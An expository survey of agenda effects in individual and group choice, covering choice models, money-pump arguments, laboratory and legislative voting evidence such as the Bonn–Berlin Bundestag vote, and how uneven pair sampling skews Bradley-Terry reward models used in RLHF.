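In pairwise comparisons, the odds are 9 to 8 for the car over the red bus and 9 to 7 for the car over the blue bus. A Bradley-Terry model based on these two results would predict odds of 8 to 7 for the red bus over the blue, or a 53% chance that the red bus wins. Under elimination by aspects, the red bus wins 67% of the time, because the buses' shared weight of 6 has no effect when they are the only options.

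### When a hierarchy changes the choice

With ten options, elimination by aspects can need up to 1,022 weights, because any subset of the options might share an aspect. In *Preference Trees* (1979), Tversky and Shmuel Sattath restricted the model to cases in which the aspects form a tree. For any two aspects, the groups of options that have them must then be separate, or one group must contain the other. This reduces the maximum for ten options to 18 weights. The car and the two buses form a simple tree, with the buses on one branch.

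Tversky and Sattath proved that imposing a top-down hierarchy on such a tree leaves the choice probabilities unchanged if the hierarchy is compatible with the tree. The two are compatible if some third tree, possibly with finer divisions, contains all the groupings of both. For example, asking the commuter to choose between car and bus, and then between the buses, is compatible. The commuter still chooses the car with probability 1/2, and chooses the red bus with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

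An incompatible hierarchy can change the probabilities considerably. Suppose the commuter must first choose between the red bus and a group made up of the car and the blue bus. The commuter chooses the group with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and then chooses the car over the blue bus 9 times in 16. The car's overall chance falls from 50% to 38%, while the blue bus's rises from 17% to 29%. The blue bus gains because the commuter often chooses the group for the car, and the red bus is then no longer an option.

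Hauser extended the theorem to markets that offer every combination of certain features, such as televisions that are either colour or black-and-white and either consoles or portables. Asking buyers to choose first between colour and black-and-white, or first between console and portable, does not affect their final choice. Grouping the colour console with the black-and-white portable does affect it. One of Hauser's examples, restated for televisions, gives colour a weight of 0.499, black-and-white 0.001, console 0.251 and portable 0.249. In a free choice, a buyer picks the black-and-white portable 0.1% of the time. When the agenda groups it with the colour console, that rises to 12.5%, because buyers choose the group half the time for the colour console it contains, and then choose the portable over the console one time in four.

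Hauser also proved the converse, that compatible hierarchies on trees and on complete sets of feature combinations are the only ones that leave the probabilities unchanged for all possible weights. In the television example, grouping the weakest of the four options with the strongest always helps the weakest.

These results cover only top-down agendas. Under the amendment procedure, the commuter ends up driving 54% of the time if the two buses are compared first and 30% of the time if the car is in the first pair. Similarity accounts for very little of that gap, which arises mainly because the car needs one win in the first case and two in the second. A Bradley-Terry judge with strengths of 9 for the car and 8 and 7 for the buses would produce the same two figures to the nearest percentage point.

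In a bracket, where every option needs the same number of wins, the effect can be slight. For the same four televisions, with weights of 3 for colour, 1 for black-and-white, 2 for console and 1 for portable, the colour console wins 50% of the time in a free choice. It wins 51% if the first round pairs sets that differ only in colour, and 49% if it pairs sets that differ only in whether they are consoles or portables. Hauser proves in general that settling the easier comparison first, here colour, helps the stronger options.

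### Choice from lists

Some theories make order part of the choice rule. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, consider a person who sees the options one after another, like an employer interviewing candidates. The same candidates in a different order count as a different list, and the employer may choose a different candidate.

Their main condition, path independence for lists, requires that cutting the list in two and choosing in stages not change the result. This is less demanding than Plott's condition because the candidates stay in their original order. Rubinstein and Salant prove that under this condition order can matter only for breaking ties. The employer in effect grades every candidate and picks one with the highest grade. If several share that grade, the employer takes either the first or the last of them, following a fixed rule that may differ from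 grade to grade. For example, an employer who hires the first candidate who is good enough, or the last one interviewed if nobody is, fits this description with two grades.

The model is easy to refute, because the condition is equivalent to requiring that removing a candidate who was not chosen never changes the choice. Rubinstein and Salant describe a chooser who keeps a current favourite and gives it a bonus in each comparison. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 11 and 12, appear in that order, and the bonus is 1.5. The first candidate counts as 11.5, so it beats the second but loses to the third. If the first candidate withdraws, the second becomes the favourite, counts as 12.5 and beats the third. The employer's choice therefore changes when a candidate who would not have been chosen withdraws.

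This employer is using the amendment procedure with a bias towards the survivor. Güney (2014), in *A theory of iterative choice in lists*, builds a separate theory on this kind of step-by-step comparison. A chooser whose pairwise choices cycle also fails Rubinstein and Salant's test, even without this bias.

An observer may not know the order in which someone considered the options. Rubinstein and Salant show that, if the order is random, their condition holds exactly when removing options never lowers the chance of choosing one that remains. Evidence that removing one option makes another less likely to be chosen would therefore refute the model.

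### Applying several criteria in turn

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, model people who apply a fixed series of criteria, discarding options at each step. They designed the model to explain the cyclical choices that experimenters often observe. In one example, a commuter compares three routes to work, A, B and C, first by traffic and then by length. B has less traffic than C, but the commuter can't compare traffic for the other pairs. C is the shortest route and B is the longest.

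When all three routes are open, the commuter rules out C because B has less traffic, and then takes A because it is shorter than B. When only two routes are open, the commuter takes A over B because A is shorter, B over C because B has less traffic, and C over A because C is shorter. These choices form a cycle, even though the commuter applies the same two criteria in the same order every time and makes no mistakes.

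The commuter makes a definite choice from the full menu, but the amendment procedure can produce any of the three routes. If A meets B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. The commuter never uses the fact that B has less traffic than C, which would have ruled C out. Splitting the choice into pairs can therefore create an agenda effect for someone whose choice from the whole menu doesn't depend on order.

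The model still requires a person who chooses one option over each of the others in pairs to choose it from the whole menu, however many criteria they use. The first criterion that separates this option from a given rival must favour it, so no criterion can eliminate it. A commuter who chose B over A and B over C, but chose A when all three were available, would refute the model.

Someone who uses only two criteria must meet a second condition. Suppose a diner picks steak from a menu of steak and fish, and still picks steak when a large selection of pizzas is added. The diner must then not pick fish from a menu of steak, fish and a few of those pizzas. Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices fit the two-criterion model exactly when they satisfy this condition and one more, that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined.

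### Is it irrational to depend on the order?

The best-known argument against cyclical preferences is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic prefers each rank to the one just below it, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays so much more. The dean offers the full professorship, then lets the academic swap it for the assistant professorship for a $20 bribe. If the academic then pays another $20 to become an associate professor and $20 more to become a full professor, the academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson argues that one can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, with similar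 examples.

A common reply is that the academic could foresee this. Suppose the academic knows about all three offers, and refusing one ends the bargaining. The academic would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would mean ending up as a full professor again. The academic prefers to stay an assistant professor and would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, the academic pays $20 for the first swap and stops there, with a contract they prefer to the original. Foresighted voters use the same backward reasoning. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tries to avoid this reply with a modified case that relies on dominance reasoning, which rejects one course of action if another is at least as good whatever happens and sometimes better.

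Money pumps exploit fixed preferences that form a cycle. The judge with strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a consistent ranking and simply makes mistakes, so the money-pump objection does not apply. A money pump also requires the chooser to accept an option given up earlier. The amendment procedure eliminates each losing option, so the process has to stop. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out a drawback of such stopping rules, which is that whoever sets the agenda may decide the result.

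Bar-Hillel and Margalit nevertheless think that cyclical choices can be reasonable. One of their examples, taken from Tversky, is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. If the employer ignores gaps of up to three points and goes by experience instead, a candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 120 and none. But the candidate with 120 beats the one with 115, because a five-point gap is too large to ignore. The employer could remove the cycle by counting every point, but would then rely on differences that the test can't measure. Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that avoiding cycles is an important requirement of rational choice but can sometimes give way to others.

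Choosing in stages can also make sense because circumstances change between the stages. Hauser describes a traveller who picks a tour company in January and one of its tours in June. One company offers two tours of Japan, and the better one includes free drinks on the plane. The other company offers a trip to Hong Kong and that same tour of Japan without the drinks. Nobody would choose Japan without the drinks from a full list of tours. But a traveller may sensibly pick the second company in January to keep both destinations open, and then choose Japan in June.

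The most practical defence of sequential elimination is that it saves effort. Manzini and Mariotti note that simple rules are valuable when time is limited, whereas a complete ranking of all the options is complicated to remember. Sequential elimination can also be almost as accurate as comparing every pair. With the strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a random order, A wins 54% of the time under the amendment procedure and 56% in a bracket, using three comparisons each. A round robin that chooses the option with the most wins, breaking ties by lot, takes six comparisons, and A again wins 56% of the time. If the order is fixed instead, a chair who knows the strengths can favour an option by choosing the order, which can move A's chance of winning anywhere from 43% to 74%. Drawing the order at random removes that power without requiring more comparisons.

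## Experiments with committees and individual choosers

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft for its members. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how preliminary meetings reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly about these, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they used the meeting to apply their theory of how agendas influence groups.

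In the votes Plott and Levine studied, members choose between sets of options, such as all the larger fleets and all the smaller ones. A member's ranking of the individual fleets doesn't determine how to vote, because one set may contain both the member's favorite and least favorite fleets. Some members might compare the sets by their best fleets and others by their worst, so Plott and Levine modelled each voter as following one of several decision rules, with a certain probability for each.

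The outcome can depend on how members compare sets of options. Suppose two members rank the fleets small, medium, large, two rank them large, medium, small, and a fifth ranks them medium, small, large. The medium fleet beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. The small fleet beats the large one, so there is no cycle. Now suppose the first vote is between the medium fleet and a set containing the other two. If members judge each set by its best fleet, the medium fleet loses by four votes to one, and the club ends up with the small fleet. If they judge each set by its worst fleet, all five vote for the medium fleet.

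Members may also differ in which rule they use. If each of the four members who dislike compromise has an even chance of using either rule, the medium fleet loses 31% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of going by the best fleet, it loses 82% of the time. If the first vote instead set the large fleet against the other two, the medium fleet would win under either rule.

So an agenda can change the result without a cycle and without anyone misrepresenting their preferences. This requires members to be short-sighted or ignorant of each other's rankings. Foresighted members would realise that rejecting the medium fleet leads to the small one, and three of the five would vote to prevent that.

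The club's vote alone could not show that the agenda had mattered, because the club met once and nobody knows what it would have chosen under a different agenda. Levine and Plott's *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975) therefore reported several series of laboratory experiments alongside the club's decision. They claimed that an agenda's influence is systematic enough for a mathematical model to capture, and they later concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". But *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* opens by saying that control through the agenda alone appears possible within a range of circumstances whose boundaries are unknown.

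### Dividing the options between subcommittees

A group free to make its own proposals tends to find a Condorcet winner if one exists. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) compared the choices of laboratory committees with the predictions of models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The majority-rule equilibrium, an option that no majority would abandon for another, was the most accurate prediction.

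Anyone who can divide the committee can use this regularity to their advantage. Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, had groups of ten people choose one of fifteen options. An administrator who partly knew the members' preferences split the people and the options between two subcommittees and chose who would chair them. Each subcommittee picked one of its options by majority vote under a simplified version of Robert's Rules of Order, a standard manual of meeting procedure. All ten members then voted between the two winners.

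The administrator had a target option but could not remove options or change anyone's preferences. In principle, the administrator can succeed by putting the target before a subcommittee whose members will favour it and arranging for the other subcommittee to choose something the target can beat in the final vote. The groups tended to choose the target, and participants thought the procedure was fair.

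This is strong evidence that splitting up a choice can give an organiser influence, but only part of that influence is an agenda effect, because the administrator also decided who could vote on each option in the first stage. If all ten members had voted at both stages, the administrator would have had fewer ways to influence the outcome. Plott and Merlob also kept the two subcommittees apart and assumed that members didn't know the administrator's purpose. They suggest that keeping people uninformed may be essential to this kind of manipulation.

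### A chair whose committee can retaliate

Members who notice a chair using the agenda selfishly may punish the chair. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, tested this with committees of three that voted on three proposals, any number of which could pass. If a proposal passed, one member gained 6 points and the other two lost 2 points each.

Selfish members would reject every proposal, whatever the voting order, because each proposal leaves two of the three members worse off. But if all three pass, each member gains 2 points overall, so the members can benefit by supporting each other's proposals. They had to do this on trust, because they couldn't talk or make binding promises.

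The experiment had 225 participants, who each played twelve rounds with changing partners. A computer drew the order of the proposals at random in half of the treatments, and a committee member acting as chair chose it in the other half. Fischbacher and Schudy also varied whether members could see how the others had voted. Nearly everyone voted for their own proposal, so the table shows how often members voted for a proposal that would lose them points.

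| Treatment | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal | Average number passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% | 1.14 |
| Secret ballot, chair sets order | 45% | 32% | 20% | 1.53 |
| Open ballot, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% | 1.75 |
| Open ballot, chair sets order | 75% | 51% | 28% | 2.16 |

The rows with a random order give the cleanest measure of the effect, because chance decided whose proposal came first. With open ballots, support for a proposal among the members who would lose from it was 15% when it came last and 67% when it came first. Members who support the first proposal can hope for a favour in return when their own comes up, but the member whose proposal comes last has no later vote in which to return a favour. Going early is therefore an advantage, whereas under the amendment procedure with sincere voters an option does better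 by entering late.

Most chairs used their control of the order to favor their own proposals, putting them first in 61% of rounds, second in 31% and last in 8%. Members whose proposals were put last retaliated. With secret ballots, they supported the first proposal only 19% of the time when it was the chair's, compared with 48% when it was the other member's. With open ballots, the figures were 60% and 76%. Members whose proposals were second were more likely to support the first proposal if it was the chair's. Despite the retaliation, chairs put their own proposals first more often as the experiment went on.

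Chairs also reciprocated more often than other members. With secret ballots, chairs whose own proposal had passed first later supported the third proposal 48% of the time, compared with 13% for other members in the same position. Committees with a chair passed more proposals on average, but the increase was statistically significant only when chairs put their own proposal second. Each treatment used only three or four separate pools of participants, so the differences between treatments are less certain than the large differences between first and last place.

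The possible packages of proposals form a majority cycle, although the experiment doesn't involve one choice among many options. Everyone prefers passing all three proposals to passing none. A majority prefers passing none to passing only A, passing only A to passing A and B, and passing A and B to passing all three. If members were selfish, they would reject every proposal in any order, so the cycle would not help the chair. The order matters because people return favours, which the theorems on sincere and foresighted voters leave out.

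### Cyclical choices by individuals

A single person can give an adviser the same opening as a divided committee if the person's pairwise choices form a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such cycles with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
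| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chances between a and e is harder to overlook, so they might prefer e to a and complete a cycle. The employer who ignores small gaps in IQ scores chooses in the same way.

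Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. For six of the eight, the majority choices across pairs formed at least one cycle. Subject 3, for instance, chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time.

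The students were not aware of this. One said he chose by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a short test with three versions of the set. With the original gambles, 13 met the criterion he had used to select the first eight. Only 6 did so when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 when he made the prizes smaller and closer together. A person may therefore rank one set of options consistently but not another.

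A second experiment used hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and gave each of them one of four sets of applicants, matched to the gap in ability that the student seemed to ignore. The students' majority choices formed a cycle in 31% of groups of three applicants. Tversky estimated that random variation alone would have produced cycles in about 20% of groups if the underlying preferences had been consistent. His model of people who ignore small gaps predicted 30%.

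Tversky chose both the people and the options to elicit cycles, so his figures are weak evidence of how common cycles are. He said he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced, and under what conditions.

### A changing ranking can look like a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that even these results were mostly compatible with consistent rankings. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just been teaching. Her ranking of the places is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, her choices on each pair split two to one, and the majorities form the same cycle as those of the three voters, although her ranking on any given day is consistent.

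This possibility undermines the usual test, which looks for cycles in a person's majority choices. Regenwetter and colleagues instead allow people to have a different ranking each time they choose, and ask whether any mixture of rankings could produce their choice probabilities. With up to five options, it can do so exactly when every group of three satisfies

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

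Subject 3's choices illustrate the reason for this condition. If this person always ranks d above e, and ranks e above a 75% of the time, then they must rank d above a at least 75% of the time. But subject 3 chose d over a only 40% of the time.

Subject 3 was the only one of Tversky's eight whose departures were statistically significant at the 5% level. Five others also broke the condition in their observed choices, but by amounts that could plausibly be sampling error with 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices from different people, and found significant departures in four, about as many as chance would produce. But this result is weak evidence about any one individual, because people with different rankings can easily produce cycles as a group.

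Their own experiment is more informative. Eighteen students, recruited without screening, each chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles. One set was an updated version of Tversky's, another had gambles with equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as films and sandwiches. Out of 54 sets of choices, two departed significantly from a mixture of rankings, which Regenwetter and colleagues point out is fewer than expected by chance alone. But both came from the same student, so they look more like a real difference in how that student chooses than like chance.

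Later analyses found more exceptions. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, review Bayesian comparisons of the mixture model with a model that places no restrictions on choices. These comparisons found strong evidence against the mixture model for three of Tversky's eight subjects, and for about a quarter of the participants in four later versions of his experiment. All of these experiments used gambles designed to provoke cycles, so the share is probably lower for ordinary choices.

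Researchers also disagree about how these people choose. Birnbaum (2010) tested models in which people ignore small differences and found that few individuals fitted any of them. Ranyard and colleagues find that about 20% of all participants better fit a model in which people weigh the gap in prizes against the gap in chances. Such a person uses all the information but can still choose in cycles if large gaps count disproportionately more than small ones.

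### How much the order would matter for one person

Tversky's subjects never eliminated a gamble, but their choices imply how much an agenda could have affected them. Suppose subject 3 had chosen among a, d and e by the amendment procedure, with the same probabilities as in the experiment and each choice independent of the one before.

| Last gamble to enter | Chance of choosing a | Chance of choosing d | Chance of choosing e |
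|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| d | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| e | 15% | 40% | 45% |

Entering last raises each gamble's chance of winning by 45 percentage points. This is also the chance that three single comparisons, one for each pair, would form a cycle. With three options the two figures are always equal, because the order matters only when the results form a cycle, and the last option to enter then wins.

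For someone who tosses a coin for each pair, the advantage of entering last is 25 points. For Tversky's eight subjects choosing among these three gambles, it ranges from 17 to 45 points, and it is below 25 for four of them. Cycles in a person's majority choices therefore don't necessarily make the agenda very powerful. For example, Subject 4's choices among a, d and e were quite consistent, and the advantage was only 17 points.

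Under the mixture model, if a person draws a fresh ranking for every comparison, the advantage of entering last can't exceed one third, or about 33 percentage points. The professor reaches that limit if she makes each comparison on a randomly chosen teaching day. Each meeting place then has a 56% chance of being chosen if it enters last and a 22% chance otherwise. If she makes all her comparisons on the same day, the order makes no difference because her ranking doesn't change.

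Repeating the comparisons on different days would make the professor's choice depend even more on the order of entry. If she settled each pair by the best of three choices, the advantage of entering last would grow from 33 points to 42, and with enough repetitions the last place to enter would almost always win. Repetition removes random errors when the underlying ranking is stable, but the professor's majority choices form a cycle, which repetition makes more consistent. She would do better to go through all the pairs in one sitting.

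## Records of real votes and real preference profiles

When voters are sincere under the amendment procedure, a chair can change the winner by reordering the pairwise votes only if there is no Condorcet winner. The share of real decisions without a Condorcet winner is therefore an upper limit on how often the order can matter under these conditions. Estimating that share requires data on how people rank all the options, which elections and legislatures seldom collect.

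### How often majorities cycle

If every voter ranked three options at random, the majorities would form a cycle 5.6% of the time with three voters and 8.8% of the time in a very large electorate. With 25 voters and ten options, there would be no Condorcet winner almost half the time.

Real rates seem to be lower, at least in large electorates. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey covered 37 studies of 265 elections, large and small, and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers have more reason to write about an election if it contains a cycle. Van Deemen regarded the question as unsettled.

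Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, reduced this selection problem by testing every suitable election in an international series of post-election surveys. Their data cover 253 national elections in 59 countries up to 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings and compared every pair.

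None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also redrew each election's sample 10,000 times to allow for sampling error. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples produced a cycle.

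Cycles were rare even when the contests were close. In the Dutch sample for 2017, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would create a cycle, and 16 extra respondents could reverse both if they all ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. But this ranking puts the centrist party last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents held it. New respondents with other rankings would mostly help one reversal and hinder the other.

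Small groups may well produce cycles more often than large ones. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. If rankings were random, larger groups would produce cycles slightly more often, so Myers's figures suggest that the voters' rankings had some common structure, which chance variation can obscure in small groups.

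Cycles can also occur in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

National elections are also an imperfect guide to legislatures. Voters judge parties largely by their position on a left–right scale, whereas a bill's opponents can design an amendment to divide its supporters.

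### Riker, Mackie and the Powell amendment

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that skilled politicians create or exploit majority cycles, and he interpreted several episodes in the US Congress as examples. Gerry Mackie reanalysed Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and found most of them unproven. Riker and Mackie disagree mainly about preferences that nobody recorded.

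In 1956, the House of Representatives considered a bill to give the states federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. The political scientist William Riker believed that the original bill would have passed. If so, majorities preferred the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended bill.

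The House voted on two of these three pairs but never on the original bill against no bill, so researchers have to infer a member's preference on that pair from the other two votes.

| Vote on the amendment | Vote on the amended bill | Preference between the original bill and no bill |
|---|---|---|
| For | For | Unknown |
| For | Against | No bill |
| Against | For | Original bill |
| Against | Against | Unknown |

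The second row holds whether or not the member voted sincerely. A sincere member who voted this way ranked having no bill first, the amended bill second and the original last. A member who backed the amendment only to defeat the bill also preferred having no bill. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the third row.

The amendment received 31 more votes than the amended bill. If the same members took part in both votes, those in the second row outnumbered those in the third by 31. For Riker to be right, members in the two unknown rows must have favoured the original bill by more than 31.

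A majority may have preferred the original bill to no bill. Southern Democrats who voted against both proposals may have wanted money for their schools without the condition, and many northern supporters of the amended bill would probably have accepted the original rather than nothing. But the roll calls don't show either preference. If a majority preferred no bill to the original, the status quo was a Condorcet winner and the amendment didn't change the outcome.

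In Riker's account, supporters of school aid could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment. They didn't, perhaps because they would have found such a vote hard to defend at home. The economist Benny Moldovanu cites an argument by Richard Fenno in *Abstimmungen im Bundestag und in der Weimarer Republik* that legislators must be able to explain their actions to their supporters, which limits how strategically they can vote.

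### The two parliamentary procedures on real rankings

Complete rankings avoid these problems of inference. Bredereck and colleagues used such rankings from PrefLib, an online library of real preference data, to calculate which options a chair could get elected by setting the agenda when voters are sincere. They compared the amendment procedure with the successive procedure, which accepts the first option that a majority prefers to all those still to come. Parliaments in Germany, France, Denmark, Norway and many other European countries use the successive procedure.

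Bredereck and colleagues used the 136 profiles (each the full set of voters' rankings) that had complete rankings and an odd number of voters. For each profile, they calculated the share of losing options that could have won under some other order.

| Profiles | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 108 with three or four options | 15.7% | 0% |
| 28 with six or more options | 9.9% | 3.4% |

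All 108 of the smaller profiles had a Condorcet winner, so a chair using the amendment procedure could not have changed any result. Under the successive procedure, a Condorcet winner can lose if it comes up too early.

These percentages are averages over losing options, so they do not directly give the number of profiles in which a chair could have changed the winner. But a profile with four options has only three losers, so if the chair could elect any of them, that profile scores at least a third. For the smaller profiles, an average of 15.7% therefore means that the chair could have changed the winner in at least 17 and at most 51 of the 108. Even the lower figure is well above the zero for the amendment procedure.

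None of the profiles came from a parliament. There are only 28 larger profiles, and they range from 6 to 242 options. The ranking of the two procedures is more reliable than the exact percentages because it also has a theoretical basis. Miller proved that every member of the top cycle can win under the successive procedure, and that only its members can win under the amendment procedure.

Bredereck and colleagues suggest that most European parliaments should switch to the amendment procedure. But they assume in their calculation that the chair can put the options in any order, and parliaments often restrict the order.

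### Voting on the extremes first

In the German Bundestag, a council of senior members decides the order of votes and by custom puts the more extreme proposals first. Moldovanu traces this practice to Bavarian courts, where judges who disagreed about a prison sentence voted on the longest proposed sentence first and then worked down.

Suppose three judges favour sentences of two, four and six years, and each prefers sentences closer to their own proposal. If they vote on six years first, only one judge supports it. Four years then wins because the judge who wanted six prefers it to two. Starting with two years also leads to four. But if they vote on four years first, it gets one vote and drops out, although it would beat either alternative by two votes to one. The middle judge then decides between two and six.

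Moldovanu and Andreas Kleiner proved a general version of this result. They assumed that the proposals lie on a line and that every voter likes a proposal less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the successive procedure puts the most extreme proposals to a vote first, sincere voting always selects the Condorcet winner. No voter has a reason to vote insincerely if the others vote sincerely, even without knowing what the others want.

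In *Insincere voting under the successive procedure*, Rasch (2014) studied one national parliament that uses the procedure and found that successful insincere voting was very rare. As Rasch points out, this needn't mean that the politicians were naive, because a politician who has nothing to gain from an insincere vote will vote sincerely.

Parliaments can use the theorem to protect a Condorcet winner without changing their procedure, but they must agree on which proposals are extreme. Moldovanu notes that this is open to interpretation in complicated cases, which leaves some room for manipulation.

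### Bonn or Berlin

On 20 June 1991, the Bundestag decided where the parliament and government of reunified Germany should sit. The official transcript, *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991), lists five motions and an agreed order of voting. The first vote was on a compromise to move parliament to Berlin and keep the government in Bonn. The second was on a motion against separating the two. If neither passed, each member would cast one vote among the remaining three motions, one for Bonn and two for Berlin, with a run-off if none won a majority.

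Members rejected the compromise, which would have separated parliament and government, by 489 votes to 148, with 18 abstentions. They then rejected the motion against separating the two by 340 to 288, with 29 abstentions.

Before the next vote, Gregor Gysi of the left-wing PDS withdrew his group's motion for Berlin. He told members that a second round would lead to widespread tactical voting, because everyone would know the results of the first. This left one motion for each city, and Berlin won by 338 votes to 320.

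The vote divided the parties internally. *Abstimmung über den Parlaments- und Regierungssitz, 20. Juni 1991* (2011), a chart from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb), shows that the Social Democrats voted 126 to 110 for Bonn and the Christian Democrats 146 to 124 for Berlin. Members from the former East Germany voted 124 to 29 for Berlin, while those from the west voted 291 to 214 for Bonn.

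If the three main choices lay on a line from Bonn to Berlin, the compromise of moving parliament to Berlin and keeping the government in Bonn was in the middle, and extremes-first voting would have left it until last. Instead it came first, like the four-year sentence in the example. A sincere supporter of either city would have voted against it, even if they preferred it to losing both institutions.

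The compromise could therefore have been a Condorcet winner despite its heavy defeat. It would have needed 330 votes to beat either city in a straight vote among the 658 members who chose one. Berlin's 338 supporters would have been enough for it to beat Bonn, but to beat Berlin it would have needed all 320 of Bonn's supporters and ten of Berlin's.

That calculation assumes that nearly everyone ranked the compromise above the city they opposed, which is doubtful because many speakers considered it essential to keep parliament and government together. If all 288 members who voted for the second motion ranked the compromise last, it could have received at most about 370 votes against either city, and would have needed almost all of them to win.

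But the second vote isn't a reliable guide to members' rankings either. At least six members voted both for the compromise and for the motion against separation, including Wolfgang Ullmann, who had also signed the main Berlin motion. They may have changed their position after the compromise failed, or supported the compromise to guard against a result they liked less. Studies of how the order of votes affected the outcome, such as Wolfgang Leininger's *The Fatal Vote* (1993), therefore have to infer members' second choices. The ballots show that a majority of those voting preferred Berlin to Bonn, but the Bundestag never held a direct vote between either city and the compromise.

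## Proofs and training experiments on reward models

Developers call the use of reward models to tune language models reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When they fit a reward model to pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, each recorded choice adds a penalty of

log(1 + exp(s(loser) − s(winner)))

and training looks for the scores with the smallest total penalty. The penalty is close to zero when the winner scores well above the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's.

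The total doesn't depend on the order of the comparisons, so the agenda here is which pairs people see and how often. If people's choices fit one score per response, any set of pairs that links all the responses leads to the same scores with enough data. Otherwise, the agenda can determine which response ranks first.

### Leaving out one pair

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, the three fitted scores are equal, as they were for the three voters' cycle.

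Suppose nobody compares A with C. The model can match the two remaining results exactly by placing A 0.405 above B and B 0.405 above C. A is then 0.81 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although A would win only 40%. Leaving out a different pair puts a different response first.

| Pair left out | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
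| A and C | A, B, C | A beats C 69% of the time | 40% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 69% of the time | 40% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 69% of the time | 40% |

Collecting more judgements on the same two pairs doesn't help, because the model already fits them perfectly. The problem can also arise when every pair is compared, but some more often than others. If A is compared with C half as often as the other pairs are compared, A still ranks first, and the model predicts that A beats C 55% of the time. If A is compared with C twice as often as the other pairs, C ranks first.

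Tuning the language model can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and gives the formula for an ideally tuned model. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and rescales the results to add to one. With β at 10, the gap of 0.81 raises the odds of producing A rather than C about 3,300-fold.

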